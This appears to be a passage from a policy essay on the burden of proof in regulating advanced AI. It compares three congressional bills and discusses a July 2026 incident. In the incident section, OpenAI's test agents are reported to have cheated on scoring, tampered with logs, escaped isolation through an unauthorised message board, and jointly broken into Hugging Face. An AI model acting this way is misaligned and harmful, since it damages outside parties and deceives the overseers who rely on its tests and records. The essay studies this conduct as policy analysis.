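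The statement's condition about public support concerns consent rather than evidence of safety. The signatories wanted the public to be able to refuse superintelligence even if it were unanimously found to be safe.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-known case against policies of this type. In a 2024 essay, they argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have neither a record of past cases, as insurers do, nor a well-tested theory from which to derive a probability. They also hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They recommend policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

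Their longer essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) adds that restrictions may increase the danger. To keep most people from having powerful AI, governments would have to monitor a technology that keeps getting cheaper. The restrictions would also concentrate AI in a few companies, whose failure would then be more serious. The two authors prefer resilience, making society better able to withstand misuse and accidents. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, leaving time to learn from mistakes.

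The argument that risk estimates are unreliable is good, but it applies equally to confident reassurance, such as Vasco Grilo's figure of one in ten million. The appeal to liberty has a similar problem, because people who fear extinction are also reasonable, and a company that builds superintelligence exposes them to that risk based on a controversial belief that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor also need to assume that the state should allow an activity when reasonable people disagree about whether it endangers others. Many liberals would accept this for ordinary products, but it is less obvious for something that might kill everyone.

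Their argument that restrictions could backfire is stronger, because it compares the harms on both sides, as Sunstein asked defenders of precaution to do. How much it counts against a prohibition depends on the forecast of gradual change, which has become harder to defend. Cotra describes an apparent acceleration in AI progress, and says that some researchers and company leaders now think the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to slow development. Measures that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to report incidents, would appeal to both camps because they would be useful whichever forecast is right.

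### Three proposals in Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the news outlet Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in what happens when no one has proved a model either safe or dangerous.

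Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, but the government could stop a model it found dangerous. This would put the regulator in roughly OSHA's position after the benzene case, though the evaluations would give it more information than OSHA had. If the regulator were unsure whether a model was dangerous, the developer could probably still sell it.

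Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. This is closest to drug law, since uncertainty would count against release. Much would depend on what happens if the agency doesn't decide in time, which is the part of drug law that Congress changed in 1962. A new office with few staff and many applications could approve models by missing deadlines if the law treated silence as approval, or hold back useful ones simply because of a backlog if it didn't.

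The SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest in giving regulators direct access to information. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so the regulator would not have to rely on what developers chose to submit. It would also make developers liable when unintended actions by their models harm third parties. Liability gives a company a reason to look for the causes of accidents, at least if the accidents are small enough for it to survive. The government could also require limits on how quickly capabilities grow, before there is a finished model to approve or reject.

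Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months. Anthropic's own schedule allows for three to six risk reports in that time, each covering newer models than the last. People died while OSHA gathered evidence on benzene between 1978 and 1987, but the evidence still applied because the chemical had not changed. If an AI regulator took nine years to meet its burden of proof, its evidence would be about models that had long been out of use.

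A legislature could combine parts of these schemes. It could require approval only for the most capable models, have the regulator's own evaluators check the evidence, and raise the standard of proof with the harm a model might do. Whatever rule it chose for the burden of proof, it would still have to say how much risk is acceptable. Kent was right to object when Brookhaven's reviewers tried to leave that out.

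### What the Hugging Face break-in changed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by writing and running code. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the company set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a very difficult test. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models.

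Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, agents had found a way to cheat on every problem in the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated from the others, used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

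Before the Hugging Face attack, someone could fairly have called it speculative that AI agents would escape their isolation, organise in large numbers and attack an outside company without being told to. This has now been observed. Cotra had expected to find that the activity started with a single agent, or that the test was designed for agents working together. She explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents had in fact been entirely separate and that several communication channels were involved. If this surprised someone who studies such risks for a living, other people were probably also too confident that test systems were isolated.

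Under Rescher's rules, the incident gives critics a provisional case. A developer that says its agents can't escape a test environment must now explain specifically what it does differently. It can no longer reply that nothing like that has ever happened, which was always a weak argument because so few people had looked.

AI agents' attempts to interfere with scoring and logs create a problem that drug regulators don't have, because a drug cannot alter the records of its own trial. If AI agents can alter theirs, a good test result is evidence of safety only if someone has separately checked that the test and its records are intact. This makes the developer's burden heavier even if the law stays the same.

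The incident happened during internal testing, so a rule that required approval only before release would not have covered it. Evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI draft, might have noticed the message board. The public learned the details because OpenAI let outsiders in. Platformer points out that American law did not require the company to disclose this much detail.

The step from here to human extinction is still speculative. Nobody has observed AI agents pursuing a long-term aim against humanity, resisting a determined effort to shut them down, or gaining the means to overpower a government. The agents in July were trying to better understand a test score. That is still alarming, since it suggests that dangerous behaviour doesn't need a dangerous goal, but a system that breaks rules to do well on a test might stop once the test ends.

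The break-in should raise a person's credence in a catastrophe only to the extent that it was more likely in a world heading for one. If someone had a 5 percent credence in an eventual loss of control and thinks such an incident is twice as likely if that loss is coming than if it is not, their credence should rise to about 9.5 percent. It should rise much less for someone who already expected clever agents to cheat and escape, whether or not a catastrophe follows.

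The critic of the engineered bacterium would be in a similar position if the strain turned up in a field next to the greenhouse. The laboratory could no longer say that the strain would stay inside, and the regulator would have good reason to stop the trials until somebody found the leak. But nobody would yet have shown that the strain could outcompete the native microbes, cross an ocean and destroy the world's crops.
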